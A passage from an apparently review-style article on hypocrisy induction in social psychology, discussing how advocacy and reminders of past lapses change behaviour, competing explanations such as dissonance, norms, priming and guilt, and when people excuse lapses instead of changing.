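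Experiments that vary the standard directly give some support. In the bullying study, all the treated pupils recalled the same kinds of lapse, but those who had argued that teachers and school staff disapprove of bullying expressed stronger intentions to help victims than those who had argued that society does. Mauduy and Mange point out that the reminder alone could not explain this difference. But without single-step groups, they acknowledge, they cannot rule out that the arguments about the norm produced the whole effect. They consider this unlikely because it would contradict 30 years of research, but few of those studies were large enough to settle the matter.

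*Social Norm Deviation as a Process Underlying the Induced-Hypocrisy Effect* also reports larger effects among people with stronger beliefs about the social norm, in a combined analysis of 602 people from three of its five experiments and two other datasets.

### From speeches to charts

The advocacy step has changed a good deal since 1991, and Fointiat noticed that researchers' descriptions of it had changed too. Early papers described the speeches as "pro-attitudinal," meaning that they expressed the speakers' own beliefs. By 1997 researchers were calling the advocacy "pro-social," and in 2004 Fointiat called it "normative," meaning that it expressed what society approves of. Personal beliefs and social norms usually coincide, since most people who believe in saving water also know that others approve of it. But a student can correctly report that society disapproves of speeding without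 personally caring much about it.

| Form of the advocacy step | Where researchers used it | Who hears or reads it |
|---|---|---|
| Videotaped speech | First condom experiment | High school students, as the participants believed |
| Signed flyer | Pool experiment | Anyone who sees the flyer |
| Individual essay | Fointiat's driving experiment | No particular audience |
| Group discussion | Fointiat's driving experiment | The other people in the group |
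| List of arguments | Bullying study | No particular audience |
| Expert's speech | Climate research described in *Consistent or inconsistent?* | The participants themselves |
| Charts of survey results | Discrimination experiment | The participants themselves |

In the last two versions, participants advocate nothing. The students in the discrimination experiment only read charts of the supposed survey results and answered a comprehension question about them. When they then recalled avoiding or staring at a foreign person, they could see that they had fallen short of what other students did, but not of any advice they had given themselves.

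Replacing public advocacy with a chart of survey results removes much of what made the original procedure distinctive. A woman who has signed a flyer telling others to take shorter showers can't easily disown the message, whereas a student who reads a chart can doubt the survey or decide that the majority has nothing to do with him. He has also made no promise to an audience, so he has no reputation for consistency to protect. Charts do have an advantage for researchers, since any effect they have cannot come from public commitment.

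Studies that left out advocacy have had mixed results. Mauduy and colleagues found that people volunteered more after they saw charts and then recalled their lapses, though the charts alone may have been enough. In *Consistent or inconsistent?*, recalling lapses after reading a text on carbon emissions made no difference to intentions. That fits the finding that the procedure does little after a weak first step, though the text may already have raised everyone's intentions.

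### Advocating in a group

Fointiat tried to strengthen the advocacy step by having people work out their arguments together in a discussion. In her driving experiment, 14 of the 22 students who did this volunteered to hand out flyers, compared with 8 of the 24 who wrote their essays alone.

The two groups of students listed about the same number of offenses, with averages of 3.04 and 2.79, so those who had taken part in a discussion did not simply have more to feel guilty about. Fointiat suggests that a discussion makes it clearer what other people approve of, whereas an essay written alone mainly brings to mind what people usually do. She acknowledges that her experiment cannot confirm this.

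Fointiat reports the difference as significant, but Fisher's exact test gives a p-value of about .075 for the same counts. Students who had just argued together may also have made similar decisions about volunteering. If the discussions had three to five members, as the essay sessions did, the 22 students came from only five to seven groups.

Fointiat had no group that only discussed the driving rules, so in this version, talking with other people about why the rules matter might be enough to produce volunteers without the reminder. She also had no reminder-only group, so she could not check whether listing offenses would have worked without any advocacy.

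### Advocating in public

Any form of advocacy can be public or private. *The Double-Edged Sword of Ethical Nudges*, a field experiment in the *Journal of Business Ethics*, compared the two with 1,377 consumers, more than the 19 comparisons behind the pooled estimate for intention had combined. The outcome was whether people wanted to sign up for an energy provider's energy efficiency app. The researchers collected statements from participants and planned to publish some of them on a website or in an annual report.

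The researchers expected hypocrisy to provoke two opposing reactions. People reminded that they do not live up to their words may want to behave like good environmental citizens, or they may resist changing a habit. If the resistance is stronger, the procedure does nothing or makes people less likely to act. Which reaction prevailed depended on whether people advocated in public or in private, and on whether they tended to think in concrete or abstract terms.

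Averages can therefore be misleading, because a procedure that encourages some people and puts off others can have an overall effect close to zero even though it affects nearly everyone. However, the study measured intention to use the app, not actual use. Registrations rose during the experiment, but technical limits and privacy rules prevented the researchers from tracing which group the new users belonged to.

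*The Hypocrisy Trap*, in Stanford Social Innovation Review, advises practitioners to have people advocate publicly and for a purpose, for example in a video for a social media campaign, because this ties the behavior to their self-image and sends a stronger signal to others. It advises keeping the reminder of their lapses private, as Jeff Stone does, on the grounds that exposing someone's hypocrisy in public will backfire.

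### Order and match

Most descriptions of the procedure put advocacy first. In the pool experiment, swimmers took the survey before signing the flyer, but this reversal is easy to overlook, and Fointiat's summary has them signing first.

A swimmer who signs a flyer reading "IF I CAN DO IT, SO CAN YOU!" just after admitting that she takes long showers knows that the claim is somewhat exaggerated. Her situation is closer to induced compliance, and she might settle the conflict by treating the flyer as a resolution to take shorter showers.

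The order may also matter because it affects what people are thinking about when they act. The last thing the swimmers read, minutes before showering, was an instruction to take shorter showers. Had the survey come last, they would have been thinking about their bad habits instead. None of the condom, shower or driving experiments randomly assigned people to one order or the other, so it is unclear whether either works better.

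The two steps also need to concern the same behavior. *The Hypocrisy Trap* recommends reminding people that they failed to do exactly what they advocated, and choosing a recent lapse so they cannot say they have changed since. In the bullying study, pupils argued that bullying is wrong and then recalled occasions when they had stood by. A pupil who has never bullied anyone can do both without feeling inconsistent. Mauduy and Mange acknowledge that this mismatch may have weakened their results, and suggest having pupils argue for helping victims instead.

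### How many lapses to recall

By Festinger's formula, each further lapse should add to the discomfort, so recalling more lapses might work better. Fointiat considered this when she checked whether the students in the discussion groups had listed more offenses.

The evidence suggests that recalling more lapses can weaken the effect. Stone and Fernandez's 2011 paper gives its finding in its title, *When thinking about less failure causes more dissonance*. In another of her experiments, Fointiat found no hypocrisy effect among participants who recalled many serious offenses.

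One possible reason is that people judge how often they do something partly by how easily examples come to mind. Someone asked to name two occasions when she wasted water can do so at once, and may conclude that she wastes it often. If asked for ten, she may run out after five and decide that she doesn't waste much. This would not explain Fointiat's result, since those participants did recall many offenses. Perhaps someone who recalls many serious offenses stops thinking of herself as a careful driver, and then has less of a good self-image to defend.

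If the effect fails in people with many serious lapses, hypocrisy induction would work worst on those whose behavior most needs to change. But people who list many lapses have usually committed more of them, and may also differ in their attitudes. Only experiments that randomly assign participants to list few or many lapses can separate the effect of the list from these differences between people.

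The number of lapses people recall also affects comparisons between the conditions. Mauduy and colleagues therefore checked that the treated groups in their discrimination experiment had recalled similar numbers. If the numbers had differed, a two-step group could have done better than a reminder-only group just because advocating had changed how many lapses people recalled.

### When a question is enough

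Some of what looks like an effect of hypocrisy induction may come from the questions alone. *The Impact of Asking Intention or Self-Prediction Questions on Subsequent Behavior* reports an average effect of d = 0.24 from asking people what they intend or expect to do. In one of its examples, 26 percent of students who had answered questions about their intentions to exercise reported exercising two months later, compared with 14 percent of students who had not.

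Some researchers explain this through cognitive dissonance. A question such as "Do you intend to exercise this week?" reminds people that they should exercise and often haven't, which is much of what the advocacy and reminder steps do together. The reviewers found little support for this explanation, but their test was indirect. They rated how uncomfortable each study's participants were likely to have felt and checked whether those ratings predicted larger effects. They also found little support for the main alternatives, including the idea that a question makes people's existing attitudes easier to recall.

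The effect was larger for behavior that society approves of, for behavior that is easy to perform, and among students. Many hypocrisy induction experiments combine these conditions, as when students can turn off a tap or volunteer for a good cause. In such experiments, the effect of questions alone may be larger than 0.24, although correcting for missing studies lowers the estimate.

This could also explain the results of reminder-only groups. At the pool, swimmers who answered only the survey had an advantage of d = 0.37 over those who did neither step, but the sample was too small to distinguish that from 0.24. The control groups in Fointiat's study and the discrimination experiment received the request to volunteer without answering any questions first, so any benefit from answering questions counted in favor of hypocrisy induction.

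Unlike the questions in the review, reminder questions ask about the past and require people to admit to lapses. To find out whether that matters, researchers could replace the usual control group with people who answer a question about their intentions. If hypocrisy induction changes behavior by the projected d = 0.41 and a simple question changes it by 0.24, detecting the difference of 0.17 four times out of five would take about 540 people in each group.

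Questions can also have the opposite effect. In some studies the review describes, asking people about a behavior they disliked made them less likely to do it. Someone who hates exercise may mainly think of how much she hates it when asked about it. Advocating exercise first might prevent this by reminding her of her reasons to exercise. If so, the advocacy step would matter most for people with mixed feelings about the standard, and least for those who already fully accept it.

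## Why does it change behavior?

Psychologists have not settled why hypocrisy induction changes behavior. The usual explanation is that people feel uncomfortable about their lapses and act to relieve the discomfort. A 1995 experiment supports this, but researchers who have asked people how they feel after the procedure have found only weak signs of discomfort. Psychologists who believe the discomfort is real disagree about its cause.

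Five explanations are in play. They overlap, but each has implications that could help to tell it from the others:

| Explanation | Why people change | What should follow if it is right |
|---|---|---|
| Threat to self-integrity | They want to go on seeing themselves as honest | Both steps are needed, and people who think well of themselves react most |
| Bad consequences | They feel responsible for harm they could have foreseen | Recalling a lapse that harmed nobody has no effect |
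| Deviation from a norm | They see that they have strayed from what others do or approve of | A more prominent norm strengthens the effect |
| Priming | The steps bring to mind an attitude they already hold | Discomfort plays no part, and recalling good behavior works as well as recalling lapses |
| Guilt | They want to make amends | Recalling lapses is enough, and any way of making amends will do |

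### Threat to self-integrity

Aronson and Ruth Thibodeau defended his explanation in 1992. It fits the procedure well because advocacy makes the lapse more serious. For example, a swimmer who wastes water while telling others not to is hypocritical as well as careless.

The weak point of Aronson's explanation is the finding by Priolo and colleagues that reminding people of their lapses can probably work without advocacy. A defender of the explanation can answer that people already have standards of their own. But someone who has broken only a private standard hasn't preached to anybody, so this answer gives up much of what made hypocrisy distinctive.

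The evidence on people's views of themselves is limited and mixed. Fointiat's tachometer experiment supports Aronson's account, but Lee's exercise trial counts against it.

Dickerson and colleagues also reasoned that someone who changes her mind because of a good argument may change it back when she hears a better one, since "there is very little of myself invested in the attitude." People who change to protect their view of themselves have more at stake, so the change should last longer and carry over to new situations. The few follow-ups of hypocrisy induction give little support to this prediction, though they were too small to rule it out.

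### Does a lapse have to do harm?

Joel Cooper and Russell Fazio proposed a different source of dissonance in 1984. They argued that people feel dissonance when they believe they are responsible for an unwanted consequence they could have foreseen, and that inconsistency alone is not enough. For example, the student who lied about the peg task had misled the next participant, and a student who argues for higher tuition fees may help to raise them.

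Hypocrisy induction looks like a counterexample to the idea that dissonance comes from the harmful consequences of one's actions, because the advocacy does good. Dickerson and colleagues pointed out that the swimmers' flyers and survey answers could only help save water, which all the swimmers wanted. If some of them felt dissonance anyway, it can't have come from the consequences of signing a flyer.

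Supporters of Cooper and Fazio's account can reply that the harm comes from the lapses. A swimmer who lingers in the shower during a drought wastes water that other people need, and a student who doesn't use a condom may infect a partner. The reminder makes them face harm that they caused or risked by choice. This would also explain why a reminder can work without advocacy, which is harder to explain on Aronson's account. Advocacy might then help by making the harm seem more serious.

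But the reply also makes the theory hard to test with this procedure, since nearly every standard researchers have used exists to prevent some harm. A fair test would need a standard that people value but can break without hurting anyone, such as keeping a diary. Participants would urge others to write every day and then recall the days they themselves skipped. If they wrote more afterwards, bad consequences could not be the reason, unless a missed day counts as a bad consequence.

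Experiments on other dissonance procedures have tried to remove the harm. Eddie Harmon-Jones and colleagues (1996) had people drink something unpleasant, write that they liked it and throw the note away, so that the lie could not mislead anyone. People who felt free to refuse came to rate the drink more favorably. The evidence is weak, though. Two of the 1996 studies had only 20 and 22 participants, according to a list of induced-compliance experiments in Sleegers, van Leeuwen and colleagues (2024), *When Replication Fails*.

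### Deviation from a social norm

Liégeois and colleagues (2017) argued that hypocrisy induction changes behavior by exposing the gap between what people do and what they believe society expects. On this account, the advocacy step works by bringing the norm to mind, and the reminder step works by showing people how far they have strayed from it. The effect need not depend on how people view their own integrity.

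This account fits Priolo's 2016 donation experiment better than Aronson's does, because the procedure worked there even when people had considered only what most others do. What others do is not a moral principle, so acting differently should not make anyone a hypocrite. The effect also seems to be larger when the advocacy step makes the standard prominent.

The discrimination experiment by Mauduy and colleagues is awkward for the norm account, because its volunteering figures suggest that the reminder may have contributed nothing. Suppose that each norm and the reminder add a fixed number of minutes to what a student offers:

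- Students who read what most others do, then recalled their lapses, offered 19.5 minutes more than the control group.
- Students who read what most others approve of, then recalled their lapses, offered 15 minutes more.
- Students who read both, then recalled their lapses, offered 34.5 minutes more.

Adding the first two figures counts both norms once and the reminder twice. Subtracting the third leaves one reminder:

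19.5 + 15 − 34.5 = 0 minutes

The estimate is very imprecise because the answers varied widely, and its 95 percent confidence interval would extend about 33 minutes either way. The reminder would account for more than estimated if two norms together have a larger effect than the sum of their separate effects.

Research on prejudice also suggests that noticing the gap may not be enough. Patricia Devine developed a questionnaire that asks people how they should behave toward members of another group, then how they think they would. People who notice a difference between their answers often feel guilty or threatened. According to Mauduy and colleagues, few studies show that this leads them to discriminate less.

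The norm account and Aronson's make different predictions only for people who hold a standard that most others reject. A vegetarian in a town of meat eaters could urge others to give up meat and then recall the times she ate it. Aronson's account predicts that she will eat less meat afterwards, while the norm account predicts that she won't, unless she compares herself with other vegetarians.

### Priming

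The two steps may work simply by reminding people of a belief they already hold. Such priming would explain the pool results quite well, since the swimmers reached the showers within minutes.

Priming is a serious rival explanation because its effect can be large enough to account for the change in behavior. Dai (2023), in *Priming Behavior*, pooled priming experiments and found a moderate effect on what people do, even after adjusting for publication bias. When the prime was itself a behavior, the effect was weaker if people had reason to value that behavior less. Priming could therefore explain why hypocrisy induction would work only on people who care about the standard. But not all priming results hold up, and the 25 laboratories that reminded people of a moral standard found no useful reduction in cheating.

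Dickerson and colleagues gave two arguments against the priming explanation. All three treated groups had been reminded of their views on saving water, but only the two-step group took significantly shorter showers than the control group. The flyer also contained no information that wasn't already in the survey or on the sign in the shower room, so signing it could not have primed the swimmers much further.

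Neither answer is convincing, because the two-step group's lead over the single-step groups may be due to chance, in which case there is no extra effect for hypocrisy to explain. The lead is also small, as it would be if repeating the message added little. Dickerson and colleagues called for another experiment to separate the effects of priming from those of dissonance.

A better comparison group would recall good behavior instead of lapses. Bran and Vaidis (2020), in *On the Characteristics of the Cognitive Dissonance State*, used such a group in a study of feelings. All participants wrote essays in favor of protecting the environment. Half then recalled things they had done in the past month that harmed it, such as taking the car for a short trip, and half recalled things that helped, such as choosing not to take the car. Both groups had the environment equally in mind, but only the first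 had a reason to feel hypocritical. If priming alone explained the change in behavior, a study that used this design and then observed behavior should find no difference between the groups.

### Guilt

People who remember doing something wrong may simply feel guilty and want to make up for it. Kenworthy and colleagues (2011) concluded in a review that guilt could be the most important reason the common dissonance procedures have their effects. Hypocrisy induction seems especially likely to cause guilt because it has people list their failures.

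Guilt would explain why a reminder of past lapses can work alone, since people can feel guilty without first giving a speech. It would also explain some of the outcomes researchers have measured. Students who recalled avoiding foreigners offered time to an antidiscrimination association, and people who recalled harming the environment gave money to an ecological one. These acts make amends for a lapse without correcting it, since someone who donates after remembering her car trips can keep driving.

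Researchers could try to separate guilt from the other explanations by letting people choose between correcting the lapse and doing an unrelated good deed. For example, people who have just recalled wasting water could choose between taking shorter showers and giving blood. Guilt should make either option attractive, whereas a wish to practice what they preached should favor shorter showers. The test is imperfect because giving blood might also restore people's view of themselves as decent, which on Aronson's account could be enough to reduce the dissonance.

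There may also be no sharp line between guilt and dissonance. Bran and Vaidis note that some researchers treat guilt as a form of dissonance, though most consider the two distinct. They suggest that people who break a norm may feel generally bad and then call the feeling guilt because the situation suggests that word. If so, asking participants whether they feel guilty or uncomfortable will not show which explanation is right.

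### Blaming the discomfort on something else

The misattribution test is the most direct way to find out whether discomfort drives the effect, because people can be wrong about why they feel bad. Suppose a student says on camera that everyone should recycle, then lists the bottles she threw in the trash last week and feels uneasy. If the experimenter has mentioned that the room's lighting makes some people tense, she may blame the lighting. She then has no reason to think that recycling more would make her feel better. A student who hears nothing about the lighting has only her own behavior to blame.

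If discomfort drives the effect, the student who can blame it on the lighting should change less. If the effect is only priming, meaning that the two steps bring recycling to mind, the remark about the lighting should make no difference, because both students are thinking about recycling.

Mark Zanna and Joel Cooper introduced the test in a 1974 induced-compliance experiment. Their 70 participants, split into seven groups, took a placebo and were told what side effects to expect. Those who expected the pill to make them tense did not change their attitudes after writing an essay against their own views, presumably because they blamed the pill for how they felt. According to Bran and Vaidis, later researchers got similar results by giving people other things to blame, including room lighting, prism goggles and the fear of an electric shock.

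Carrie Fried and Aronson (1995), in *Hypocrisy, Misattribution, and Dissonance Reduction*, applied the misattribution test to hypocrisy induction, with recycling as the behavior. Participants spoke in favor of recycling, and some recalled their own failures to recycle. Some could also blame features of the room for how they felt. Those who did both steps and could not blame the room were the most willing to volunteer for a recycling organization. The procedure lost its advantage when people could blame the room.

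This is the best evidence that hypocrisy induction works through discomfort, but it does not show what kind of discomfort. A student who felt guilty or worried about straying from a norm could have blamed the room for that feeling just as easily. The study also measured offers to help, not recycling itself.

A misattribution test compares the procedure's effect when people can blame the room with its effect when they cannot. Because it compares two differences, it needs twice as many people per group as a simple comparison. If the procedure has an effect of d = 0.75 that disappears completely when people can blame the room, the test needs about 56 people in each of four groups, or 224 in all, for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. For an effect of 0.41, the figure projected for behavior, it needs about 750 in all, roughly ten times as many as the early condom and shower experiments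 had.

Fointiat, Somat and Grosbras (2011), in *Saying, But Not Doing*, found that the effect of hypocrisy induction depends on which way of reducing their discomfort people are offered first. After the induction, some participants could first change their behavior and then trivialize the lapse (decide that it did not matter much). Others had these options in the reverse order. In each group, some had something else to blame for their discomfort and some did not.

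Having something else to blame for their discomfort affected only the first option people were given. Fointiat and colleagues conclude that misattribution is not a permanent or efficient way to reduce dissonance. Perhaps people who blamed the room felt better for a few minutes, then felt uneasy again before they reached the second option. Or perhaps people with nothing to blame had already relieved their discomfort through the first option, and so had no more reason than the others to use the second. Either way, an experimenter who asks people how serious their lapses were before measuring their behavior could miss a real misattribution effect.

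Bran and Vaidis report that people can misattribute dissonance to pleasant things, such as cartoons and comedy routines. It is hard to see how someone could mistake an unpleasant feeling for the effect of a cartoon. This led Cooper and Fazio to propose that dissonance begins as neutral arousal, a state of physical alertness that people then interpret as good or bad based on the situation. Most researchers still think dissonance is unpleasant from the start.

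Misattribution is also easy to invoke after the fact. In an experiment by Croyle and Cooper (1983), students who chose to write an essay against their own views showed more skin conductance responses, a sign of arousal, than other students, but did not change their attitudes. Croyle and Cooper suggested that the students had blamed their arousal on the recording equipment. That may be true, but if dissonance theory can explain both attitude change and its absence, neither result tests it. Sleegers and colleagues give misattribution and trivialization as examples of how the theory risks becoming impossible to disprove.

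### Measuring the discomfort

Researchers can also ask people how they feel. Priolo and colleagues tried to pool the results for hypocrisy induction, but too few experiments had measured discomfort to reach a conclusion. Bran and Vaidis cite three studies in which people felt worse after being reminded that they had not done what they advocated. But in McCartan's study, drivers who went through the procedure reported no more discomfort than the other groups. The physical evidence that Bran and Vaidis review, such as skin conductance, comes from other dissonance procedures.

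The measures of dissonance are poor. The most common is the Dissonance Thermometer, on which participants rate a list of feelings. Researchers treat the ratings of "uncomfortable," "uneasy" and "bothered" as the sign of dissonance. Bran and Vaidis point out that scores are usually close to the lowest possible value, which makes differences between groups hard to see. Researchers also change the items and the scoring from study to study. In at least one experiment, the procedure affected ratings of negative feelings toward oneself but not ratings of discomfort, which is closer to what one would expect from guilt.

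Bran and Vaidis therefore tried a general measure of emotion, covering pleasure, arousal and dominance (feeling in control), with 102 French students. The students read seven quotations about protecting the environment, wrote their essays, and recalled either harmful or helpful behavior, saying when and where each instance had happened. They then rated their feelings on scales from −4 to +4. Bran and Vaidis had preregistered their prediction that students who recalled harmful behavior would feel less pleasure and more arousal.

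| Feeling | Recalled harmful behavior | Recalled helpful behavior | Difference (d) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pleasure | 1.98 | 2.19 | −0.19 |
| Arousal | 1.31 | 1.02 | 0.25 |
| Dominance | 1.19 | 1.45 | −0.25 |

The effect sizes in the last column are calculated here from the published averages and standard deviations. Pleasure and arousal differed in the predicted direction, but none of the three differences was significant, and a test of all three together just missed significance (p = .06). With about 51 students in each group, a difference would have to reach roughly d = 0.4 to be significant. The study therefore makes a large effect on feelings unlikely, but a moderate one is still possible. Even the students who had just recalled harming the environment rated their mood as fairly pleasant.

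Bran and Vaidis then took into account how many instances each student had recalled, which averaged 4.35 out of a possible seven. Students who recalled more harmful behavior felt less pleasure, while those who recalled more helpful behavior felt more, and the difference between these trends was significant (p = .01). Festinger's formula would suggest this result, but the researchers had not planned the analysis or assigned students to recall a particular number of instances. Students who recalled only one or two harmful acts were in a better mood than those who recalled only one or two helpful ones, perhaps because they were relieved that so little on the list applied to them.

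Recalling more lapses may therefore make people feel worse, but other experiments suggest that it can weaken the effect on behavior. No study has shown how the number of lapses, the discomfort and the change in behavior are related.

### What the induced-compliance replication implies

Vaidis and colleagues' replication tested induced compliance, not hypocrisy induction. Reminding students that they could refuse did not affect their attitudes, but it did make them feel freer. They rated their freedom to decline at 6.50 on a nine-point scale with the reminder and 4.44 without it. Arguing for higher fees had a small effect on attitudes compared with writing about something neutral (d = 0.26).

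Critics argued that 4.44 was too close to the middle of the scale for the second group to have felt a real lack of choice. Sleegers and colleagues, who include several members of the replication team, replied that low-choice groups in nine earlier studies had reported even more freedom, and that researchers had taken all nine studies as support for dissonance theory. They also said they had not set out to disprove the theory and had not tested other procedures.

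The failure of choice manipulations matters less for hypocrisy induction than for Cooper and Fazio's theory, which requires people to feel responsible for what they have done. Experiments on hypocrisy induction mostly vary advocacy and reminders of past lapses, not choice. If choice is unnecessary, that would also remove one objection to versions in which people only read a chart and never agree to advocate anything.

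The findings on discomfort are more directly relevant. On a five-point scale, students who had argued against their own views rated themselves more uncomfortable than those who wrote the neutral essay (2.13 against 1.87, d = 0.22) and more conflicted (2.61 against 1.89, d = 0.58). Inconsistency does seem to feel at least mildly bad, which gives some support to the assumption behind hypocrisy induction. The sample was far larger than in any study of the procedure itself.

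But the discomfort did not explain the change in attitudes. If it did, the difference between the two groups should have shrunk when comparing students who felt equally uncomfortable, but it grew from 0.46 points to 0.51 when the researchers adjusted for feeling uncomfortable and to 0.63 when they adjusted for feeling conflicted. Among students who argued for higher fees, those who felt worse were less favorable to the increase. Similarly, in a smaller experiment by Bran and Vaidis with 130 students, arguing for higher fees made students feel less pleasure, but how much pleasure they felt did not predict their attitudes.

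This could still be consistent with dissonance theory. Students who strongly opposed higher fees may have felt worst about the essay and also been the least likely to change their minds. Students also rated their feelings after giving their attitudes, so those who had changed their minds may already have felt better and remembered the essay as less unpleasant. The replication was not designed to test these explanations. Still, dissonance researchers have long said that discomfort drives people to change, and the largest study of any dissonance procedure found no sign that it does, so researchers studying hypocrisy induction can't take that part of the theory for granted.

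The replication also suggests that published effect sizes may be too large. Earlier meta-analyses had put the average effect of induced compliance at d = 0.81 and 0.51. Most of the experiments that Sleegers and colleagues list from this literature had fewer than 25 people per group, and none were preregistered. The pooled effect of hypocrisy induction on intention, about 0.75, comes from similarly small studies. If it shrank in the same proportion as from 0.81 to 0.26, it would be about 0.24, no more than the average effect of asking people about their intentions. The proportion need not be the same, and the two procedures may differ. But lack of expertise would not explain the result for induced compliance, because Stone, Fointiat, Priolo and Mauduy, who have all run hypocrisy induction experiments, took part in the replication.

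## When do people excuse the lapse instead of changing?

People are more likely to excuse a lapse when making an excuse is easier than changing their behavior. When experiments let people choose between correcting the lapse and doing an unrelated good deed, most of those who had both advocated the standard and been reminded of their lapses corrected the lapse. In other experiments, people decided that the standard mattered less than they had said, or that they had no need to change. The evidence on most conditions that favor excuses comes from one or two small studies each, and some of the results conflict.

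### Ways out of the inconsistency

A swimmer who has signed a flyer about short showers and remembered her own long ones has several ways to feel better:

| Way out | What she might think | Does she save water? |
|---|---|---|
| Change the behavior | "I'll be quick today." | Yes |
| Weaken the attitude | "Saving water matters less than I said." | Perhaps less than before |
| Trivialize the lapse | "Two extra minutes is nothing." | No |
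| Affirm herself elsewhere | "I give blood, so I'm a decent person." | No |
| Point to others | "Everyone lingers after a swim." | No |

Festinger's ratio, D / (D + C), falls whichever of these she picks. Suppose, with invented numbers, that her long showers give a D of 6 and that C is 2, so the ratio is 0.75. If she decides that the showers matter half as much, D drops to 3 and the ratio to 0.6. If she thinks of her blood donations, or of all the other swimmers who linger, she might add 4 to C, lowering the ratio to 0.5. A short shower also adds to C, since she can't undo the long ones, so the formula doesn't favor saving water over excusing the lapse.

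People can also avoid the discomfort before it starts. In *Moral Hypocrisy*, Batson, Thompson and colleagues (1999) described two ways people can fail morally and still see themselves as moral. They can see their behavior as moral when it wasn't, or they can avoid comparing it with their standards. The first two studies showed the importance of avoiding the comparison. The reminder step is meant to force that comparison, but people can still use any of the ways out listed in the table.

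### Condoms or a donation

Stone, Wiegand, Cooper and Aronson (1997), in *When exemplification fails*, tested how people prefer to resolve their hypocrisy. They induced hypocrisy about condom use in students. Some could then only donate to a project for homeless people, while others could donate or buy condoms.

When donating was the only option, 83 percent donated, the same share that bought condoms in the 1994 experiment. When students had both options, 78 percent bought condoms and 13 percent donated. Most students would therefore accept an unrelated good deed as a substitute, but few chose it when they could address the lapse directly.

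The researchers explained this by arguing that hypocrisy calls a student's honesty into question, and that only following her own advice can restore it. A donation shows that she is generous, but she still tells teenagers to use condoms and doesn't use them herself. The choice itself may add to the pressure, because a student who passes up cheap condoms a few minutes after recommending them has lapsed again.

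The students may also have chosen condoms over donating because they had spent the session thinking about condoms, or because buying them gave the students something for their money. The second experiment addressed a different objection, based on Claude Steele's theory of self-affirmation. The theory holds that people want to see themselves as good overall, which implies that they should prefer whichever deed reflects best on them. Participants still tended to address the lapse directly, even when the alternative mattered more to their general sense of worth.

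These results make it harder to interpret experiments in which people could only volunteer or give money, because participants might have accepted any respectable offer. The results also bear on how a campaign should end. If a water office stops people on their way to the showers, reminds them of their lapses and then asks them to donate to a river charity, some may donate instead of taking shorter showers.

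Buying a few discounted condoms is also an easier way to make up for a lapse than giving up a car, and in daily life people have more than two options. The order of the options may matter too, as it did in the misattribution experiment by Fointiat and colleagues. Asking people how serious their lapse was before offering them a chance to correct it may let them excuse it first.

### Deciding that change is unnecessary

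The 2022 study *Consistent or inconsistent?* looked at people's excuses. One group recalled their failures, a second rated how often they had done the same six environmentally friendly things, and a third served as the control. All 222 participants then rated 23 possible obstacles to changing their lifestyle, which the researchers grouped into six kinds.

| Rating (1 = not at all) | Recalled failures | Control | Recalled good behavior |
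|---|---|---|---|
| Negative feelings | 2.66 | 1.93 | 2.22 |
| Change is unnecessary | 2.62 | 1.94 | 2.32 |
| I don't know how to change | 4.01 | 3.53 | 2.98 |
| I have already done enough | 2.32 | 2.37 | 2.99 |
| Intention to change | 5.39 | 5.39 | 4.91 |

People who recalled their failures felt worse than the control group by about 0.8 standard deviations, based on the paper's figures, which is a much clearer sign of discomfort than Bran and Vaidis found. They also agreed more that change was unnecessary (d = 0.57, p = .01), and their intentions were no stronger than the control group's. So people can feel bad about their lapses and still find a reason to carry on.

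The paper's abstract lists a second excuse, not knowing how to change, but the evidence for it is weak. People who recalled failures gave this reason more than people who recalled good behavior, but not significantly more than the control group. The researchers say they cannot tell whether it was an excuse, since some participants may really not have known what to do.

Average agreement with even the first excuse, that change was unnecessary, stayed in the lower half of the scale, so most people who recalled their failures still rejected it. The researchers showed that the excuse became more popular and that intentions did not change, but they did not show that the excuse kept intentions from rising.

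Besides the missing advocacy and the number of lapses, *Consistent or inconsistent?* offers two reasons for the null result on intentions. Travel, shopping and recycling are habits, and strong habits are hard to break even when people change their minds. Participants also rated the obstacles to acting before they rated their intentions, which may have given them a justification for not acting. The control group rated the same obstacles, but participants who had just recalled their lapses had more discomfort to explain away, so they may have relied more on that justification. Asking some participants about their intentions first would test the second explanation.

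The people who recalled good behavior were the most inclined to say that they had already done enough. Their intentions were also the lowest, though not significantly so. Campaigners who rely on praise risk prompting the same reaction, and researchers who ask about past behavior to establish a baseline may be doing so without noticing.

### Asking for reasons

The way an experimenter asks about lapses can also lead people to excuse them. *Justifying our own counter-normative behaviors as a route for hypocrisy reduction?* reports two studies in which participants first argued for protecting the environment. Some then described times they had acted against that goal, while others justified having done so. Hypocrisy induction made people more willing to volunteer only when they had described their lapses. In the second study, people who justified their lapses reported less discomfort and anxiety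 than people who described them.

This may help to explain why the Michigan State student's study failed. She gave participants a list of common reasons for not practicing safe sex, and each could serve as an excuse. But it can't be the whole explanation, because the ordinary reminder step also has people examine or generate a list of their reasons for not doing the right thing, according to an article by Stone and Fernandez quoted by Medical Xpress. A student may think of a reason such as "there was no condom in the house" as part of what happened or as a defense, and the experimenter can't control which.

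How much people think about their lapses also matters. In *When thinking about less failure causes more dissonance*, Stone and Fernandez asked participants who had advocated sunscreen to recall either two or eight failures to use it. Among those who gave the task little thought, 68 percent of the people who recalled eight failures took a free sample, compared with 39 percent of those who recalled two. The pattern reversed among those who thought carefully, and 82 percent of those who recalled two failures took a sample. Perhaps people who think little judge themselves by how many failures they listed, while people who think hard about eight failures start to excuse them.

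### Lapses that others can trace

Carrie Fried, who had run the recycling experiment on misattribution with Aronson, published two more recycling studies in 1998. They tested what happens when people are personally identified with the lapses they recall. Participants spoke in favor of recycling and then recalled times they had failed to recycle. To Fried's surprise, the procedure had no significant effect on the behavior of people who were identified with their lapses.

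In Fried's second study, identified participants did seem to feel dissonance, but they reduced it by rating recycling as less important. That is a bad outcome for a recycling campaign, because people waste as much as before and are less convinced that waste matters. One possible reason is that when people can't deny a lapse and think somebody knows about it, lowering the standard is one way to look less bad.

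Fried's result supports Stone's advice to remind people of their lapses in private. But the swimmers in the pool study and the drivers in McCartan's simulator behaved better than the control groups even though they knew the experimenter was aware of their lapses. In both cases the experimenter was a stranger who showed no disapproval. The outcome seems to depend on whether people expect to lose standing, though nobody has varied that directly.

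In the Stanford Social Innovation Review excerpt from his book, Michael Hallsworth writes that induced hypocrisy works when people feel guilt and backfires when they feel shame. Psychologists usually define guilt as a feeling about something a person did and shame as a feeling about the kind of person she is. Trying to induce guilt without shame is sensible but hard, because the two feelings tend to occur together. In *The emotional and attitudinal consequences of religious hypocrisy*, Yousaf and Gobet (2013) had people advocate religious behaviors that they had not recently practiced to their own satisfaction, and both guilt and shame rose compared with a control group.

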